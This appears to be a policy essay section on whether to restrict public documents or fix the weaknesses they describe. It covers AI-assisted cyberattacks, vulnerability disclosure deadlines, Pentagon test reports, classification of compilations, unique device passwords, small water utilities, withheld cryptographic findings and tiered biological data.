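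Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their estimates don't show whether the gap has changed since. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

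A half-year gap between closed and open-weight models is short compared with the life of industrial equipment. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow hacking tasks. Forescout's researchers used Opus 4.6 to take over an industrial controller. GLM-5.2 might not manage the same attack, because the AISI tasks cover subjects such as reverse engineering and web applications. But a utility can't assume that only closed models, which their providers monitor, will be able to give this kind of help.

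Open-weight models can also use published security information. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. No provider's search policy could have prevented this, because the model was available to download and the fixes were public.

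Open models can look up a manual almost as well as the best closed models. Finding a page and copying a password from it doesn't require the strongest model, and Li and colleagues showed that a fairly small one can learn to browse well. A provider's limits on search are therefore least effective against the simplest misuse of public documentation. They are more likely to delay misuse that still requires the best closed models.

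AISI calls the misuse risk from open-weight models "persistent and irreversible", but wants governments and developers to weigh it against the benefits. Users can run these models privately, adapt them and avoid depending on a company that may change or withdraw its service. A utility might well prefer to analyse its network plans on its own computers rather than send them to a provider.

Provider controls still matter because some attackers, including the one in Monterrey and the CyberAv3ngers group, have used commercial models. Anyone who switches to a private model to avoid these controls has to use a somewhat weaker one and pay for the computers to run it.

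## Should the documents be restricted, or the weaknesses they describe removed?

Controls on AI services don't affect someone who runs a private model or reads the manual directly. Publishers can also restrict the document, or manufacturers and owners can remove the weakness it describes, so that reading it no longer helps an intruder.

The choice depends largely on how long it takes to remove the weakness. An owner can change a password in minutes but may keep a vulnerable controller for twenty years, and nobody can change the way a virus infects a cell.

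### What a delay is worth

The best case for restricting a document is that it buys time, even if the secret eventually gets out. Suppose attackers need A days to make use of a published flaw, and owners need F days to fix it. If F is larger, the owners' equipment is open to attack for F − A days. Restricting the document slows attackers by d days, because they have to discover the flaw some other way. It also slows owners by e days, because some of them don't hear about the flaw or can't tell whether it affects them. The exposure becomes

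(F + e) − (A + d)

so restriction helps only if d is larger than e. With invented numbers, attackers who need 10 days and owners who need 40 leave 30 days of exposure. If secrecy costs attackers 20 days and owners 5, the exposure falls to 15. If it costs attackers only 2 days, the exposure rises to 33. And if the owners never fix the flaw, secrecy only postpones the day when the exposure begins.

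Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives the vendor 90 days to repair a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes its report 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

The deadline is a compromise in an old dispute over when to disclose flaws. Vendors prefer to keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but a vendor under no pressure may never fix it, and its customers can't guard against a flaw they don't know about. Immediate publication would inform customers and attackers on the same day.

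In July 2025 the team added an earlier step as a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis, who heads the team, wants to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap. CyberScoop describes this as the period when the original vendor has a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't passed it on to users. For instance, a phone maker that uses another company's component can leave its customers unprotected for months after that company has fixed the component.

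In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change. A product's name is little help to a person looking for a flaw, but it is more useful to an attacker whose agents can search the whole product. The group that Anthropic traced to Changsha used its agents this way.

AI also weakens the assumption that attackers learn little until the report appears, which is the basis for the 30-day grace period. Wijayadi and colleagues found that agents could often work out a flaw from its repair, and Epoch AI had an open-weight model turn Firefox fixes into attacks before users had received the fixes. Withholding the written description therefore delays attackers less than it used to, and vendors can gain more by delivering the fix faster.

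Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. While legislators were negotiating the act, security experts objected that governments would collect a list of unrepaired flaws, which could leak or tempt intelligence agencies to use it.

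### Taking back what is already public

Restricting a document after years of free access delays misuse much less, because people have already copied it. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office took down the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Defense Department feared that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

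The office had removed only the links. On August 17, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone with the right address could still open the reports on the department's website. POGO then posted its own copies. Foreign intelligence services had had up to 25 years to save the older reports, so the removal mostly inconvenienced people who had not saved copies, such as reporters and ordinary citizens.

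Restricting the reports may also make the weapons worse. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 1983, partly because soldiers had died in Vietnam with rifles that were known to jam. In a letter protesting cuts to the office, two members of Congress described the public reports as a way to make sure that the military fixes critical deficiencies (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Officials who want a weapon in service can more easily ignore a bad test result when the report isn't public. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card to see the reports, although the law requires the office to publish them online.

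The Pentagon's worry about AI has some basis, since Lermen and colleagues showed how well models can piece scattered facts together. The worry applies more to future reports, which no adversary has saved yet. The office could publish the finding that a vehicle failed its tests and keep the exact conditions of the failure in a classified annex. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would be available only on the restricted site.

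### Can harmless items make a secret?

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) already lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the whole reveals an association or relationship that no single item reveals, and if that association meets the usual standards for classification. The previous order had the same rule, and the US Navy told its classifiers to consider using it because of the large volume of data the Navy was storing and transmitting, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

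The order remains in force. In March 2026 the government's Information Security Oversight Office reminded agencies that the order governs their use of AI, and prohibited staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet (ISOO, 2026). The notice gives no guidance on secrets that a model might assemble from unclassified files.

Some classification specialists think the rule is a mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter based on a 1992 article, starts from the principle that nobody can divide a secret into parts that are all harmless. If an adversary can assemble a secret from unclassified pieces, officials should have classified at least one of them. Classifying the compilation achieves nothing, because the adversary can collect the same pieces and make another.

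The chapter also gives an arithmetical argument. By definition, releasing an unclassified item does no damage to national security, so releasing n of them does n × 0 = 0 damage. This holds only if damage adds up item by item, and often it doesn't. For example, several facts about a woman in a small town can each be harmless alone but identify her when combined.

The chapter's practical objections are stronger. In one hypothetical case it discusses, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, so officials must decide whether to classify a list of 23, or of 499. In 1976 a federal court ordered the Defense Department to release a list of report titles. Each title was unclassified, but the department had classified the list because it might reveal the direction of its research.

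The chapter makes an exception for compilations in which an expert has selected what matters or commented on it. That distinction was sensible in 1992, because interpreting a list, unlike copying it, took a specialist. It is less clear now that an AI agent can do some of the selecting and interpreting for anyone. This makes the rule more tempting to officials but less useful, because an adversary with its own agent doesn't need the government's compilation.

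The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a manufacturer's manual, a plant's job advertisement or a supplier's press release. Their publishers would do better to follow the chapter's principle and withhold the one piece that readers will miss least. A supplier can leave the software version out of its press release without hurting anyone, but a security advisory has to include it because owners need it.

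### Designing for a reader who knows everything

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on secret designs. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should still be safe if the enemy steals the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Petitcolas (2023) generalizes this in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, arguing that any secret may leak, so a system should have few of them and make them easy to replace. Petitcolas also notes that the principle requires engineers to assume, while designing a system, that the enemy will know the design, but doesn't oblige anyone to publish it.

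A shared default password fails this test badly. It is a single secret that protects every unit of a product, it is printed in the manual, and the manufacturer can't replace it once the units are in customers' hands. Suppose a company sells 100,000 controllers with the same password, 20% of the owners never change it, and 5% of those controllers are reachable from the internet. Then anyone who reads the page can log in to

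100,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 1,000 controllers

Now suppose the factory gives each controller its own random password and prints it on a label inside the cabinet. An engineer following the manual reads the password off the label, but a remote intruder can't get it from the manual. Someone who photographs a label can use it to get into only that controller. The company can therefore leave the manual online and let an AI agent quote it to anybody.

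Guessing wouldn't help much either. Eight random characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, give 36⁸ or about 2.8 trillion possibilities. At ten guesses a second, an attacker would need about 4,500 years on average. The password has to be properly random, though. If the factory derives it from the serial number, an attacker who works out the formula can again use one secret against every unit.

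The label may be missing when the maintenance engineer arrives at night, so the device also needs a password reset that works only for someone standing in front of it. A unique password doesn't fix flaws that let people in without logging in. Owners need patches for those, and Dragos considers passwords and patches together necessary but not enough.

### Laws against shared passwords

Several governments now restrict shared default passwords or press manufacturers to abandon them.

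| Measure | What it asks of manufacturers | What it covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | A unique password for each device, or a forced change before first use, if people can log in from outside the local network | Most internet-connected devices sold in the state | In force since January 2020 |
| UK product security regime | A password that is unique to each product or chosen by the user, a contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period of security updates | Consumer products | In force since April 2024 |
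| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and repairs for flaws | Most hardware and software with a data connection, including industrial equipment | Reporting duties since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
| US secure-by-design guidance | An end to default passwords | Manufacturers in general | Voluntary |

The British rules are the most specific about passwords. They forbid simple counting sequences, such as one password ending in 1 and the next in 2. But they apply to consumer goods such as cameras and baby monitors, not to the controllers in a waterworks. The European act will matter more for industry because it covers such equipment. In the United States, CISA urged manufacturers in 2023 to stop shipping default passwords, and in 2024 it invited software companies to sign a pledge that included reducing them, but there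 is no penalty for ignoring either request.

Solid evidence that these measures have reduced attacks is hard to find, though the problem they address is certainly real. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, mostly by trying about 60 factory logins. It didn't need AI or browsing. The Polish and Monterrey intrusions also suggest that passwords matter, but two cases can't show what a law achieves. Researchers would have trouble isolating a law's effect because manufacturers sell the same models in many countries and often improve several features at once.

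All these laws apply to products sold after some date. They leave the old ones in place.

### Old equipment and small utilities

Industrial equipment remains in use after design practices have changed. A utility may run a controller for decades, long after its maker has stopped issuing updates, and replacing it can mean shutting down the process it controls. If one in 20 of today's controllers is retired each year, half will still be running in ten years, even if every new one is secure.

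In the meantime, owners have to protect the controllers they already have. In their August 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell them to patch their controllers, take them offline and turn on password protection. The agencies also recommend testing every update in a separate environment before installing it, and warn that owners who leave maintenance to contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

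A large power company can follow this advice, but a village waterworks has no separate test environment and perhaps one employee who understands the pumps. About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky. They add that about 80% of the country's water systems lack even basic protections, and that attackers exploited this weakness in the summer of 2026.

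Regulation hasn't removed the weaknesses. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to extend existing rules to cybersecurity, but withdrew after water companies objected and opponents went to court. The agency also has no authority over many small systems. A bill from two senators would set standards that vary with a system's size and provide $600 million a year. Shared equally among some 50,000 systems, that is $12,000 each, which wouldn't pay for a security specialist but could pay for someone to visit, change the passwords and disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. In a pilot programme in Texas, security companies already look for and deal with weaknesses at no cost to the utilities.

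OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. They also argued that AI gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories sell those tools. AI can find and repair flaws in software, and it could help a small utility read its manuals, but a person still has to go to the pumping station to fix the equipment there.

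Hiding the manuals would hurt these utilities most, since their staff can't change a setting if they can't find out where it is.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Some weaknesses have no patch, but owners can replace the whole system. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world is moving to new algorithms and can still reject the bad ones.

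In December the same company made the opposite choice, after it and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had told the US government about them, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Nobody can repair the weaknesses, because they lie in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt quickly. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

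This is close to the ideal case for delay. Nobody had published the findings, so there were no copies to track down, and system owners have alternatives to move to. The delay may still be short. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued a day earlier that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports careful disclosure when people need time to protect working systems, but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries would continue theirs. The joint statement cites her on this point. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her position is common among cryptographers.

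Secrecy causes problems here too. The government has not said which algorithms are weak, and the experts who could explain are keeping quiet, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Google's team names the affected product and withholds only the flaw, but here the public knows neither the affected algorithms nor their flaws. A bank with thousands of systems knows what to move to but can't tell which system to move first. Naming the algorithms would help the bank set priorities, but it would also show every hostile laboratory where to look, and a capable model might find the weakness from the name alone.

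### Facts that nobody can patch

Biology doesn't even have the option of moving to a new standard. If a paper shows which changes help a virus spread, no update can make the finding false. Vaccines and other defences may take years to develop, and for some threats there may never be any. Restricting a document is therefore more useful in biology than in computing, provided the restriction begins before publication.

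In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data be graded by risk, much as laboratories are graded by safety level. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data, chiefly data that link a pathogen's genetic sequence to dangerous traits such as how easily it spreads. Vetted scientists could still use these data in secure computing environments.

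Such a scheme would limit both ways a model can obtain a fact. If the data never appear on the open web, developers can't train on them by accident and an agent can't fetch them later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a fairly small share of documents supplied most of the dangerous biology in their models, which gives some reason to think this could work. The scheme would do little about papers that are already public.

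Microsoft researchers had tried something similar in October 2025. They reported, also in *Science*, that proteins redesigned with AI could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers, who improved it. The researchers left the most sensitive data out of the paper and deposited them with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva that checks who is asking for them and why. The makers could patch the screening software, though not the biology. A supplier's check on an order is one of the few points where a defender can intervene after the information is public.

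The people who most need restricted data are often working on defences. A vaccine designer wants to know exactly which changes make a virus more dangerous, and during an outbreak a week's wait for approval can lead to deaths. Scientists in poorer countries may find it harder to prove that they qualify, which is also a problem with Wybitul's proposal to check AI users. Restrictions also give power to whoever controls access. GISAID, a database of virus sequences that requires users to register and accept its terms, became indispensable during the Covid-19 pandemic, but some scientists have complained that it suspended their access without a clear explanation.

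Governments could not easily impose these tiers through the classification system. The US executive order on classification bars officials from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, and it doesn't cover data that the government neither owns nor controls. Funders, journals and databases would have to agree on the rules instead, and a laboratory abroad could ignore them.

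The benefit of withholding a paper also depends on who the attacker is. Most novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues failed even with access to every public protocol, so withholding one more paper would hardly have affected them. It would matter more to a trained biologist who lacks a particular result. Such people are few, but they are much more capable of using the result.
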